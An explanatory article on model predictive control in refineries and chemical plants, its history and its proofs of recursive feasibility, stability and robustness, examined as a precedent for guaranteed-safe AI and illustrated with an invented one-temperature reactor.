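# Model predictive control in chemical plants as a precedent for guaranteed-safe AI

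## What does predictive control do in a chemical plant, and what does guaranteed-safe AI promise?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of running an industrial process by computer. At regular intervals, often once a minute, the controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast temperatures, pressures and compositions. It looks for the sequence of adjustments with the best predicted result within specified limits, carries out only the first adjustment, then starts again with fresh measurements. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s for oil refineries and power stations, and it has since spread through the chemical industry. Control theorists later proved that, under stated assumptions, a suitably designed MPC controller will never break its limits.

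In 2024, a group of AI researchers used the name "guaranteed-safe AI" for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety relative to an explicit model of the world. Model predictive control is a natural precedent to examine because it has controlled dangerous equipment for half a century using a model and a list of limits.

### One control cycle

The calculation uses three kinds of quantity. A manipulated variable, or input, is a quantity the controller can set, such as a flow or the target for a valve. A controlled variable, or output, is a measured quantity that should stay at a target or within limits. A disturbance, such as a change in the temperature of the incoming feed, affects the outputs, but the controller cannot change it. In a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, one controller might adjust two oil flows and an air flow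 to control two temperatures and the composition of the exhaust gas.

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) compared the commercial products of the time and found much the same cycle in all of them. The controller first reads every measurement and a status flag showing whether the sensor is working. It also checks the equipment it is about to use. If a valve is already fully open, the controller may only move it towards closed. If an operator has taken a control loop out of service, the controller treats that loop as another disturbance.

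The next step, estimation, corrects the forecast for past error. Most products subtract the predicted output from the measured one and add the difference to all later predictions. If a thermometer reads two degrees above the forecast, the whole forecast rises by two degrees. This assumes that whatever caused the error will persist unchanged. Only two of the products in the survey used a Kalman filter, a statistical method that infers the plant's full internal condition from its measurements.

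The controller then determines which variables it can currently control. Two neighbouring temperatures in a distillation column may respond almost identically to every available input, so trying to control them separately would produce huge, erratic input changes. Commercial controllers avoid this by no longer trying to control the combination of temperatures that the inputs barely affect, or by penalising large input changes.

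The controller then solves two optimisations. The first, a steady-state calculation, finds the best resting point that the limits and current disturbances allow. It runs every cycle because a new disturbance or an operator's change to a limit can shift that point. The second, a dynamic calculation, finds a good path from the plant's present condition to the resting point. The controller sends only the first move of that path to the plant and discards the rest, because the next measurement will allow a better plan.

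### The optimisation problem

Qin and Badgwell write the dynamic calculation in a general form that approximately covers every product they surveyed. With squared penalties, which most of the products use, the controller at time step k solves this problem:

```
minimise     Σ (j = 1…P)     ‖y(k+j) − r(k+j)‖²_Q  +  ‖s(j)‖²_T
           + Σ (j = 0…M−1)   ‖u(k+j) − u*‖²_R      +  ‖Δu(k+j)‖²_S

subject to   x(k+j) = f( x(k+j−1), u(k+j−1) )          j = 1…P
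             y(k+j) = g( x(k+j), u(k+j) )              j = 1…P
             y_low − s(j) ≤ y(k+j) ≤ y_high + s(j)     j = 1…P
             s(j) ≥ 0                                  j = 1…P
             u_low ≤ u(k+j) ≤ u_high                   j = 0…M−1
             Δu_low ≤ Δu(k+j) ≤ Δu_high                j = 0…M−1
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u, Δu | the inputs, and their change from one step to the next |
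| y, r | the outputs, and the path they should follow |
| x | the internal state of the plant, from which the model computes the outputs |
| f, g | the model: f gives the next state, g the outputs |
| u* | the resting value of the inputs from the steady-state calculation |
| s | slack: the amount by which an output may overstep its limit |
| P | the prediction horizon, the number of future steps in the forecast |
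| M | the control horizon, the number of future moves in the plan |
| Q, T, R, S | weights that set the price of each kind of deviation |

The notation ‖v‖²_Q means vᵀQv, a weighted sum of squares, which for a single variable is Q times v². The first line of the objective penalizes plans that stray from the desired output path or violate output limits. The second line penalizes inputs far from their resting values and abrupt input changes.

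In the usual industrial form, the limits on u and Δu, such as a valve's range, are hard constraints that the optimiser's plan must satisfy. The slack s turns the output limits, such as a temperature limit, into soft constraints, which the plan can violate at a penalty.

When the model is linear and the penalties are squares, the problem is a quadratic program, which means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface within a flat-sided region. It has no local minimum other than the lowest value, and standard software solves it reliably. Engineers usually choose P long enough for all the planned moves to take full effect. The problem sets no limits beyond step P and does not ensure that a permitted plan will still exist at the next cycle.

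### Between the economic optimiser and the valves

A predictive controller is one layer in a stack of four. In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell describe, a plant-wide optimiser computes the most profitable steady settings about once a day. An optimiser for each unit refines them about once an hour, often with a more detailed model. The predictive controller uses the refined settings as its targets and acts about once a minute. The basic loops below it act every second, and each holds a single flow, pressure, temperature or level at a set value. Most of these loops are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The predictive controller usually adjusts the loops' set values rather than moving the valves directly. The safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down at a trip limit, is separate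 from all four layers.

Before MPC, engineers built the once-a-minute layer from PID loops, timing blocks and switches that selected the higher or lower of two signals. The layer had to move a unit from one steady state to another without crossing limits on the way, and it was often hard to design from these parts.

The task is harder because the most profitable operating point of a unit often lies where several limits meet. More feed yields more product until, for example, a compressor reaches full speed or a furnace reaches its maximum temperature. Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who published the first industrial applications, argued that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the money comes from then moving the set point closer to the limit. If a temperature must not exceed 500 degrees and swings by six degrees either way, the set point can be no higher than 494. A controller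 that cuts the swing to two degrees allows a set point of 498.

Richalet's group reported that one refinery column earned an extra $150,000 a year because it could draw off more of its light product, and that two columns in a PVC plant saved $220,000 a year in energy. The sales argument has hardly changed since. AspenTech, a leading supplier, promises that its current controller will "Maximize throughput by safely operating closer to constraints". Plants buy MPC to use up safety margin that poorer control had forced them to leave, rather than to add protection.

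### From IDCOM to QDMC

The optimal control theory of the early 1960s generally left out limits. Qin and Badgwell count this among the reasons it had little effect on the process industries, along with nonlinear plants, uncertain models and a workforce that had either never learned the theory or thought it impractical. A 1967 textbook clearly described the idea of planning ahead, applying the first part of the plan and then planning again. Industry's contribution was to make this work on operating units.

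Two groups developed predictive control independently, and both first applied it in 1973. Richalet's group in France called its software IDCOM, for identification and command. The software represented the plant by its impulse response, which is how an output responds over time to a brief pulse in an input, and steered each output along a smooth curve towards its target. An iterative procedure checked the limits as it ran.

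The other group was at Shell Oil in the United States, which called the method dynamic matrix control (DMC). *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) traces it to a doctoral proposal that the Shell engineer Charles Cutler wrote in 1969. Its first requirement was that the controller adjust its inputs by a profit criterion, whereas most optimal control minimised an error. Another was that it allow for set points at their maximum or minimum, which the process must approach but never exceed. Cutler got to try the idea in 1973, when a strike left staff running Shell's New Orleans refinery. As process manager of the catalytic cracking department, he needed nobody's permission, and he wrote the program while locked in the refinery for three or four months.

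The version of DMC that Shell engineers presented in 1979 calculated its moves by least squares, which does not account for limits. A companion paper in 1980 described a workaround: when a planned input came close to its limit, the program added an equation to push it back. Shell's next version, QDMC, stated every input and output limit as an inequality in a quadratic program, the form that the equations above still have. Cutler and two colleagues described QDMC in 1983, and a fuller account followed in 1986. Shell reported good results on problems with up to twelve inputs and twelve outputs. With QDMC, however, a large disturbance could leave the program with no solution, so later products added soft and ranked limits.

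The best-known count of installations is now dated. Starting in mid-1999, Qin and Badgwell asked vendors for figures and counted more than 4,600 applications, over twice the total in their survey five years earlier. Refining made up 67% of the applications that vendors had classified by industry. The largest application, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. The total is imprecise because each vendor decided what to call an application. A single entry could represent a whole chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. The survey also left out systems that operating companies had built or installed themselves.

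More recent sources don't give a comparable total, so any current worldwide figure would be a guess, but MPC is clearly routine in refining and large-scale chemical production. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, including engineers from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, wrote in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that the process industries often consider MPC a required solution. Skogestad and Adams report that most of the world's larger refineries still use even the original DMC form extensively. In *Scaling a Process Control Product* (2026), Nielsen, Theisen and colleagues at the equipment maker GEA treat MPC as a mature product and ask how a supplier can look after a growing number of installations.

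### A reactor with one temperature

An invented reactor makes the cycle concrete in numbers small enough to check by hand. Let x be the deviation of its temperature from a reference value, and let each control step follow the rule

x(next) = 1.2x + u + w

Here u is the control action, negative for cooling and positive for heating, and w is a disturbance that no instrument measures directly, such as a change in the feed. The factor 1.2 represents a reaction that gives off heat and runs faster as it gets hotter. Without control, any deviation grows by a fifth at every step, which makes the process unstable. The equipment can supply only |u| ≤ 1, and the temperature must satisfy |x| ≤ 8. A hotter reactor makes more product per hour, so a higher x is more profitable.

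Suppose that x is now 3, the controller currently estimates w to be 0.1, and the target is 4. The steady-state calculation finds the action that would hold the reactor at 4, which is u = −0.9, since 1.2 × 4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 4. The dynamic calculation then finds a path to that state. Setting u = 0.3 would bring the reactor to 4 in a single step, but u would then have to drop to −0.9, and a penalty on abrupt moves makes a more gradual plan preferable. One such plan is u = 0, then −0.54, then −0.9, with forecast temperatures of 3.7, 4 and 4.

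The controller applies u = 0 and measures again. The thermometer shows 3.75 where the forecast was 3.7. The controller puts the difference down to a larger disturbance and raises its estimate of w to 0.15. Holding the reactor at 4 will now take u = −0.95, and the new plan opens with −0.65 where the old one had −0.54. (The correction goes into w because, as Qin and Badgwell explain, simply adding the error to later predictions fails for an unstable process.)

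The limit on cooling matters before the limit on temperature. With w at 0.1, holding the temperature at a target of 4.5 would take the entire cooling capacity, u = −1. That target is still far below the temperature limit of 8, so a controller that considered only the distance to 8 would badly overestimate its ability to correct the temperature.

### What guaranteed-safe AI promises

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems at least as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants, because tests can reveal unsafe behaviour but passing them does not show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

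The definition of guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. A world model is a mathematical account of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses a proof or a numerical bound to establish how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the reactor, the world model would be the equation for x and the possible values of w. The specification would be |x| ≤ 8, and the verifier would have to show that the controller keeps x in that range.

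The specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution by including more possibilities than will occur. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation also qualifies, as does an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as computing power grows. The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system. Even a neural network that nobody can interpret would qualify if the verifier could establish the guarantee for the network or its outputs.

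All of this holds relative to the world model, and the real world may differ from it. To account for this, Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so if ε is one in a thousand, the lower bound for a single day is only about 24%. If ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.9% for a day and about 59% for a year. The true probabilities may be much higher, but a strong guarantee over a long period requires a very small ε.

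In their proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in automated controller design, and cite guarantees that a controller will keep a physical system inside a safe region. They aim to go much further, to settings where nobody yet knows how to write the specification, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

The eight worked examples in their paper are translating computer code, self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis, managing computing centres, bug-free replacements for existing software and hardware, screening DNA orders, and stabilising the climate. Process control is not among them. Ammann's later *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published in May 2026, does list "industrial process control" among possible applications, alongside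 medical-device controllers and water treatment, but only in one line of an appendix. The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, and Ammann places industrial processes among the richer systems to attempt as the tools mature.

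## How can a controller prove that it will never run out of permitted moves?

The industrial optimisation checks no limits beyond its prediction horizon, so a plan can meet every limit it checks and still bring the plant to a state from which no later plan can meet them all. This can happen in the invented reactor, whose temperature follows x(next) = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 8. For now, the disturbance w is zero.

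### How the reactor gets trapped

Suppose a controller looks one step ahead and, because heat is profitable, chooses the hottest next temperature within the limit. From x = 4.8, full heating takes the reactor to 1.2 × 4.8 + 1 = 6.76. Full heating from there would overshoot, so the controller cools slightly, with u = −0.112, and reaches the limit of exactly 8. Both moves were permitted. But from 8, even full cooling gives 1.2 × 8 − 1 = 8.6, so the problem is now infeasible and the controller cannot keep the temperature within its limit.

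The fatal move was the first one. With full cooling, x(next) = 1.2x − 1, which is the same as

x(next) − 5 = 1.2 (x − 5)

At exactly 5, full cooling therefore just balances the reaction. Above 5, the excess over 5 grows by a fifth at every step under full cooling, and faster with less, so the state eventually passes 8. The same happens in reverse below −5, where full heating is too weak.

A longer horizon detects a coming violation earlier but does not guarantee that the controller can prevent it. From x = 6, full cooling gives 6.2, 6.44, 6.73, 7.07, 7.49, 7.99 and 8.58, which exceeds the limit at the seventh step. A controller with a horizon of up to six steps therefore accepts x = 6, although the violation is already unavoidable. If a six-step controller always takes the hottest next temperature that its horizon allows, it goes from 4.8 to about 6.21 and has no permitted six-step plan at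 the next cycle. It then detects the violation several steps in advance but cannot prevent it.

A controller can run out of permitted moves even in a plant with no runaway reaction. The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* use a plant in which one variable accumulates another, as position accumulates speed. If the limit on the input is tight enough, the first optimisation has a solution but the next has none, much as a driver can be going too fast to stop before a wall that is still some way off.

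### Ending every plan in a safe set

The remedy is to require every plan to end inside a terminal set, a range of temperatures within which the controller can always keep the reactor. For any x between −5 and 5, the action u = −0.2x holds the temperature steady, since 1.2x − 0.2x = x, and it never needs more than the available |u| = 1. The range |x| ≤ 5 is therefore an invariant set and can serve as the terminal set. From 4.8, the least cooling the one-step controller can now apply is u = −0.76, which takes the reactor to 5, where full cooling can hold it indefinitely.

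The proof of recursive feasibility works for any horizon length N. Suppose the controller has a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that meets every limit and gives forecast temperatures x₁, …, x_N, where x_N is in the terminal set.

1. The controller applies u₀. Because the model is exact and there is no disturbance, the reactor moves to x₁, as forecast.
2. Drop u₀ from the plan. The remaining moves lead from x₁ through the same temperatures as before, so they still meet every limit.
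3. The shortened plan has N − 1 moves, one too few. Append the terminal action −0.2x_N. The equipment can supply it because |x_N| ≤ 5, and it leaves the temperature at x_N, inside the terminal set.
4. The result is an N-move plan that meets every requirement, so the new problem is feasible. The same argument covers the next cycle, and by induction every later one.

For example, a controller that plans two steps ahead from a temperature of 4 might choose the moves −0.3 and −0.5, with forecast temperatures of 4.5 and 4.9. After making the first move, it can keep the planned −0.5 and add a move of −0.98, which ends at 4.9 again.

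The proof requires only that this shifted plan exists. The controller need not follow it, so the optimiser can choose a better one. The proof holds regardless of the optimiser's search method or objective, provided that it returns a plan within the limits. One finite calculation and one fact about the terminal set therefore guarantee a permitted move at every future step. Guaranteed-safe AI aims for a verifier that produces this kind of result, which would depend on the world model in the same way.

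The argument holds only under narrow conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists disturbances, estimation errors, changing constraints and incomplete solves as cases that need further analysis. Plant operators routinely adjust limits during a shift. If an operator lowers the reactor's limit from 8 to 4 while the temperature is 4.5, full cooling can lower the temperature only to 4.4, so the problem immediately becomes infeasible.

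### A terminal cost makes the plant settle

Recursive feasibility allows the reactor's temperature to stay at 5 forever or wander between −5 and 5. Stability also requires the temperature to settle at its target and, if it starts close to the target, to stay close.

Let the target be x = 0, and let each step cost ℓ(x,u) = x² + u², which penalises both the deviation and the effort. The controller minimises the sum of these stage costs over the plan plus a terminal cost F, which stands in for everything after the horizon. For a plant with the model x(next) = f(x,u), the standard conditions are that the terminal set X_f lies within the limits and that

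```
for every x in X_f, some permitted input u gives
    f(x, u) in X_f                            (the set is invariant)
    F( f(x, u) ) − F(x)  ≤  −ℓ(x, u)          (the terminal cost falls)
```

The first line is enough for recursive feasibility. The second gives stability, as long as the stage cost is zero only at the target and the optimal cost is small for small deviations. Grüne (2013) writes in *Nominal Model Predictive Control* that the first systematic account of these conditions was probably *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000). Nikolaou notes in *Model Predictive Controllers* that successful industrial applications came almost two decades before a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints.

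In the reactor, the terminal action u = −0.7x halves the deviation at each step. With F(x) = 2x², the terminal cost falls from 2x² to 0.5x², a drop of 1.5x². The stage cost is x² + 0.49x² = 1.49x², which is slightly less than the drop, so the inequality holds. The equipment can supply this action only while |x| is at most about 1.43, so |x| ≤ 1.4 can serve as the terminal set.

The stability proof compares the cost of the shifted plan with that of the old one. Dropping the first move removes its stage cost, ℓ(x₀,u₀). Appending the terminal action adds one stage cost but lowers the terminal cost by at least as much. The shifted plan therefore costs no more than the old optimum minus ℓ(x₀,u₀). The new optimum is no higher than that, so the optimal cost falls at every cycle by at least the stage cost just incurred. Since the optimal cost cannot drop below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards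 zero, and the deviation shrinks with them. Control theorists call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function, as with the energy of a pendulum with friction.

For a one-step controller at x = 1, the best move is u = −0.8, which takes the reactor to x = 0.4. The optimal cost is 1.96, of which 1.64 is the stage cost. The proof therefore bounds the optimal cost at the next cycle by the remaining 0.32, and its actual value is 0.31.

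### Computing the terminal set

For a linear plant, the designer usually first fixes a terminal action of the form u = Kx, often the one that would be optimal without limits. The terminal set is then the largest region in which this action respects every limit now and at all later steps. With linear limits, the region normally has flat sides, so the controller still solves a quadratic program. An ellipsoid is easier to describe, but it covers less of the region and makes the optimization problem harder, though still convex.

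A designer who wants more range can look for the largest invariant set without fixing the action beforehand. One method starts with every state inside the limits and repeatedly discards those from which no permitted action leads back into the remaining set. In the reactor, the upper edge moves from 8 to 7.5, 7.08 and 6.74, and approaches 5 without reaching it. None of these intermediate sets is invariant, so a designer who stops the calculation early has a false guarantee. Another method starts from the single state 0 and repeatedly adds every state that one permitted action can bring into the current set, which gives upper edges of 0.83, 1.53, 2.11 and so on. Each of these sets is invariant, so a designer who stops early still has a valid guarantee, but over a smaller operating range.

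*Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (Johansson and Taghavian, 2024) computes a terminal cost for linear controllers that is valid throughout the largest invariant set, which gives the controller the widest possible range of recursively feasible states. In the reactor, no such method can include the edge at x = 5. Only full cooling avoids escape there, and it leaves the temperature and the terminal cost F unchanged, but stability requires F to fall by at least the stage cost, which is 26. A terminal set that guarantees stability can therefore extend arbitrarily close to 5 but cannot include it.

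For a nonlinear plant, the usual approach is to approximate the model by a linear one near the target, design the terminal action and cost for that linear model, and leave some slack in the inequality to absorb the approximation error. The terminal set is then made small enough that the slack covers the error. If the reactor instead followed x(next) = 1.2x + 0.1x² + u, then with u = −0.7x and F = 2x² the inequality would hold only up to x = 0.05, because the linear design left almost no slack. With F = 3x² it would hold up to about 2.1, and the limit on cooling would become the tighter restriction.

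This method is safe but local, and the largest invariant set of a nonlinear plant is much harder to compute. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains that exact computation is impossible in general, and that the classic guarantees fail when the set is only approximate. If a numerical method made a small error and put the edge of the reactor's set at 5.1, a plan could end there, and even under full cooling the temperature would rise to 5.12, outside the set. The paper proposes a control scheme to address this.

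### What the terminal set costs

A terminal set shrinks the range of states from which the controller can start. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) therefore recommends a large terminal set. The table compares the exact highest reactor temperature from which each version of the controller can start.

| Horizon (steps) | No terminal set | Plan ends between −5 and 5 | Plan ends between −1.4 and 1.4 | Plan ends at exactly 0 |
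|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 6.21 | 5.00 | 3.55 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.48 | 5.00 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 4.91 | 4.87 |

The true boundary is 5. Without a terminal set, the controller accepts states from which no sequence of moves can keep the plant within its limits, while a small terminal set makes it reject states that it could have managed. The simplest design requires the plan to end at a single resting point, which is trivially invariant and needs no set calculation, but this shrinks the range of accepted states the most.

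A longer horizon recovers much of this range but adds variables to optimise at every cycle. A larger terminal set shifts the effort to the design stage. This work is trivial for one temperature, but the number of inequalities needed to describe an exact set can grow very quickly with the number of states. The olefins plant in Qin and Badgwell's survey has hundreds of inputs and outputs, far too many for designers to expect to compute the exact set. A large plant would need a simpler and smaller terminal set, or a different argument.

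### A long horizon instead of a terminal set

A controller needs no terminal set if the region inside the limits is itself invariant, meaning that from every permitted state some permitted move leads to another permitted state. The reactor's range |x| ≤ 8 is not invariant, and Grüne warns that checking for invariance is very difficult in general.

Even without a terminal condition, a long horizon can ensure that the controller always has a permitted move, if the objective penalises distance from a target that the plant can hold. Suppose that the reactor's target is 0 and that its controller minimises x² + 10u², summed over the moves of the plan. The heavy weight on u² discourages cooling. With two moves, the objective includes only one future temperature, so the controller cools too little and the reactor drifts from 4.8 to 5.24, where even full cooling can't bring the temperature down. With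 three moves, the controller applies full cooling at 4.8, which lowers the temperature to 4.76, and the reactor eventually settles at 0.

Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* that, for any closed region strictly inside the largest invariant set, a sufficiently long horizon makes the controller both recursively feasible and stable. The required horizon may grow rapidly as the region approaches the edge of the invariant set. The result applies to linear plants with quadratic costs and convex limits, provided that some linear feedback would stabilise the plant if there were no limits.

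A designer can calculate a sufficient horizon in advance, but it may be longer than necessary. Grüne gives a formula that uses only a bound on the ratio of the optimal cost to the lowest possible stage cost in the same state. For the reactor near its target, where no limit interferes, the formula guarantees stability for horizons of nine steps or more, although three are enough. The formula is the best possible for the information it uses, but a designer who relies on it makes the controller compute six unnecessary steps in every cycle.

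None of this helps the heat-seeking controller at the start of the section. With a horizon of N steps, it accepts a next temperature of up to 5 + 3/1.2^(N−1), which is above 5 however large N is. The long-horizon proofs depend on the cost pulling the plant towards a resting point. That pull is missing when the cost draws the plant towards its limits, as the economics of a refinery often do. A target just below 5 would restore it, but whoever sets the target would have to know that 5 is the boundary.

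The most recent work narrows the gap between the two approaches. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) adds M steps to the N-step plan and multiplies the stage costs of the added steps by a weight λ. It assumes that in a region Ω around the target, where the optimal M-step cost is at most β, each move of an M-step controller lowers that cost by at least a fraction α of the stage cost. If λ is at least 1/α, the weighted cost of the added steps behaves like a proper terminal cost inside Ω.

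No constraint requires the plan to be in Ω at step N. But an optimal plan that is outside Ω at step N cannot have entered Ω earlier, so its cost is at least d for each of the first N steps, where d is the lowest stage cost outside Ω, plus more than λβ for the tail. So if the optimal cost is no more than Nd + λβ, the plan must be in Ω at step N, and recursive feasibility and stability follow. The controller could check this condition using the optimal cost, which it computes anyway. Raising λ enlarges the certified region until it covers every state that the plant can steer to a chosen neighbourhood of the target within N steps. The designer no longer has to construct a terminal set or a terminal action, but must still establish that suitable values of α, β and M exist.

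### Testing a controller after it is designed

A third approach leaves the controller as it is and searches for a state in which it fails. *Oops! I cannot do it again* (Löfberg, 2012) presents such a test for linear MPC. The test looks for a starting state that has a permitted plan but from which the controller's chosen move leads to a state that has none.

It is difficult to express "has no permitted plan" as something an optimiser can search for. Farkas' lemma, a classical result, makes this possible. It states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply each by a non-negative number and add the results to get an obvious contradiction. For the one-step controller at x = 8, the temperature limit requires u ≤ −1.6 and the equipment requires −u ≤ 1. Adding the two gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.6. Löfberg searches for a starting state and a set of multipliers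 together. This is a bilevel programming problem, meaning one optimisation inside another, because the controller also chooses its move by solving an optimisation.

For the heat-seeking one-step controller, x = 5.5 is such a counterexample. The controller moves to 7.6, and from there even full cooling leads to 8.12. If the search instead proves that no counterexample exists, every feasible state leads to another feasible state, so recursive feasibility follows by induction without a terminal set.

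The test requires a nonconvex search, whose solution time can rise steeply with the size of the problem. The test is also strict when it covers every feasible starting state. The three-step controller above would fail because it accepts x = 6.5, from which it cannot stay in the safe range, even though it never leaves that range if it starts strictly between −5 and 5. A designer would have to restrict the test to a region that the controller does not leave, which again means searching for an invariant set. *Once upon a time step* (2023) uses Farkas' lemma in the design itself to ensure that permitted inputs will exist at the next step, and it also allows for disturbances.

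### Feasible, stable and safe

A controller can be feasible forever without being stable. Boccia and colleagues give the example x(next) = 2x + u, with both x and u between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the only permitted action is u = −1, which leaves the plant at 1. Every later problem has a solution, but the plant never gets closer to its target of 0.

Nikolaou describes a more damaging case, in which a process responds to an input first in the wrong direction and then, one step later, twice as strongly in the right one. The only hard constraints were on the input, so the optimisation always had a solution. With a three-step forecast and a single planned move, the controlled process was still unstable, and increasing the penalty on input changes did not stabilise it. Requiring the plan to end at an input that would hold the output at its set point, together with a suitable penalty on input changes,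 made the process stable.

Infeasibility does not always mean danger. If the reactor's five-step plan must end at exactly 0, the problem has no solution at x = 4, yet u = −0.8 would hold the temperature there indefinitely. The optimiser fails only because it cannot meet the end requirement, which the designer added for the proof. The equipment's behaviour then depends on a fallback, such as turning some hard constraints into soft ones, and the proof of recursive feasibility does not cover that fallback.

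A controller could always find a permitted plan and still let the plant enter an unsafe state, because the unsafe states need not coincide with the controller's own limits. *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws* (Holaza, Takacs and colleagues, 2015) presents a direct test for safety. The engineer specifies a set of unsafe states, and a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, determines whether the linear plant can enter them under its controller.

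Even a perfect proof covers only what the engineer specified. The reactor proof covers the temperature at each control step, but not the temperature between steps or the pressure. If the vessel would rupture at 7, a controller with a recursively feasible limit of 8 could rupture it without violating any constraint.

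## Does the proof survive disturbances and an inexact model?

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes the reactor always moves to exactly the forecast temperature. Suppose the heat-seeking controller, whose plans must end between −5 and 5, has taken the reactor to 5, where full cooling only just balances the reaction. A disturbance of 0.01 then raises it to 5.01. No permitted move leads back to 5, so the next problem is infeasible. Even with full cooling and no further disturbance, the temperature passes 8 after another 32 steps.

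### How a tiny error can undo stability

*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents controllers that provably settle at their target when the model is exact, but can become unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. The same group had already traced the problem to hard limits on the plant's state, and to terminal constraints combined with short horizons, in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003). In their examples the plant can stay well inside the feasible region and still not settle, which is more serious than the expected failures at the very edge of the safe range.

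The stability proof relies on the optimal cost falling at every cycle. It shows that the cost falls if the plant reaches the forecast state, but a disturbance leaves the plant slightly away from that state. If the optimal cost varies continuously with the state, a small displacement barely changes it, so the cost still falls by almost as much. But the optimal cost can jump between neighbouring states, because a hard limit may allow a short route to the target from one and force a long detour from the other. Suppose the optimal cost is 10 at the current state, 7 at the forecast state, and 11 just beyond it. A tiny push past the forecast state then turns a fall of 3 into a rise of 1, and if this keeps happening, the plant never settles.

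Linear plants with quadratic costs and linear constraints do not have this weakness, according to Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. For nonlinear plants, Grimm and colleagues showed that a continuous control law or a continuous optimal cost is enough for some robustness. Designers cannot assume either. Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that MPC frequently produces a discontinuous control law.

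### When an ordinary controller is robust anyway

Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright point out that most industrial controllers ignore disturbances when they plan. The controllers still measure the plant and replan at every cycle, and this feedback can give them what control theorists call inherent robustness.

Allan and colleagues prove inherent robustness for a broad class of nonlinear plants. The proof assumes that the model and costs are continuous and that the stage cost grows with distance from the target. The inputs may have hard limits, but limits on the plant's state must be soft. The terminal cost must meet the usual stability condition, and the terminal set must consist of all states whose terminal cost is below some value. If disturbances and measurement errors are then small enough, every later optimisation problem is feasible and the plant settles near its target, with smaller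 errors bringing it closer. This holds even if the optimal cost is discontinuous. The optimiser doesn't have to find the best plan, as long as its plan is no worse than a feasible starting plan, normally the previous one shifted by a step.

The margin comes from the terminal action, which moves states on the boundary of the terminal set into its interior. For the reactor, a five-step controller whose plans must end between −1.4 and 1.4 accepts temperatures up to 3.55. Its first move must bring the forecast temperature to at most 3.26, the limit from which the remaining four moves can reach the terminal range. Any disturbance up to 0.29 therefore leaves the reactor within the accepted temperatures. A ten-step controller accepts temperatures up to 4.42 but tolerates disturbances of only up to 0.12, and a twenty-step controller accepts 4.91 but tolerates only 0.019. A longer horizon lets the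 controller start closer to the true boundary, where there is less room for error.

The general theorem has two gaps when used in a safety case. It proves that a suitable δ exists but doesn't give its value, and because the state limits are soft, a temperature can exceed its limit while the controller remains feasible and stable. *Harmonizing the use of optimization and feedback in process operations and control* (Rawlings and McAllister, 2023) extends the result to random disturbances, but again only to sufficiently small ones. In a lecture, Rawlings (2025) reminded students that every control system fails under large disturbances, and gave the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as the example.

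### Planning for every disturbance

A guarantee for a particular plant needs an explicit disturbance bound. From here on, we assume that |w| never exceeds 0.2 in the reactor. With full cooling and the worst disturbance, the next temperature is 1.2x − 0.8, which is no higher than x only if x is at most 4. Above 4, a disturbance that stays at 0.2 will eventually drive the temperature past 8 whatever the controller does, so no method can guarantee a range wider than −4 to 4.

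Min-max control is the most direct approach. The plan must respect the limits under every possible sequence of disturbances, and the optimiser picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. For a linear plant, checking the extreme values of the disturbance at each step, here −0.2 and 0.2, is enough. A ten-step plan still has 1,024 such sequences, and a twenty-step plan has over a million. For a nonlinear plant, the number of sequences to check can be infinite (Mayne, 2015, in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*).

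A research team at Shell tried min-max control on a standard test problem for a company workshop in 1988. Rawlings and McAllister recall that it was no more robust than an ordinary controller, which puzzled everyone present. A few years later, Mayne explained that the optimiser had been looking for a single sequence of inputs to suit every disturbance, without accounting for future measurements of the plant.

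In the reactor, such a fixed plan lets every early disturbance grow by a fifth at each step. After nine steps the forecast temperature is uncertain by 4.16 either way, so no fixed plan can guarantee that the temperature ends between −4 and 4. The problem is infeasible even when the reactor starts at 0, where the real reactor would be easy to control.

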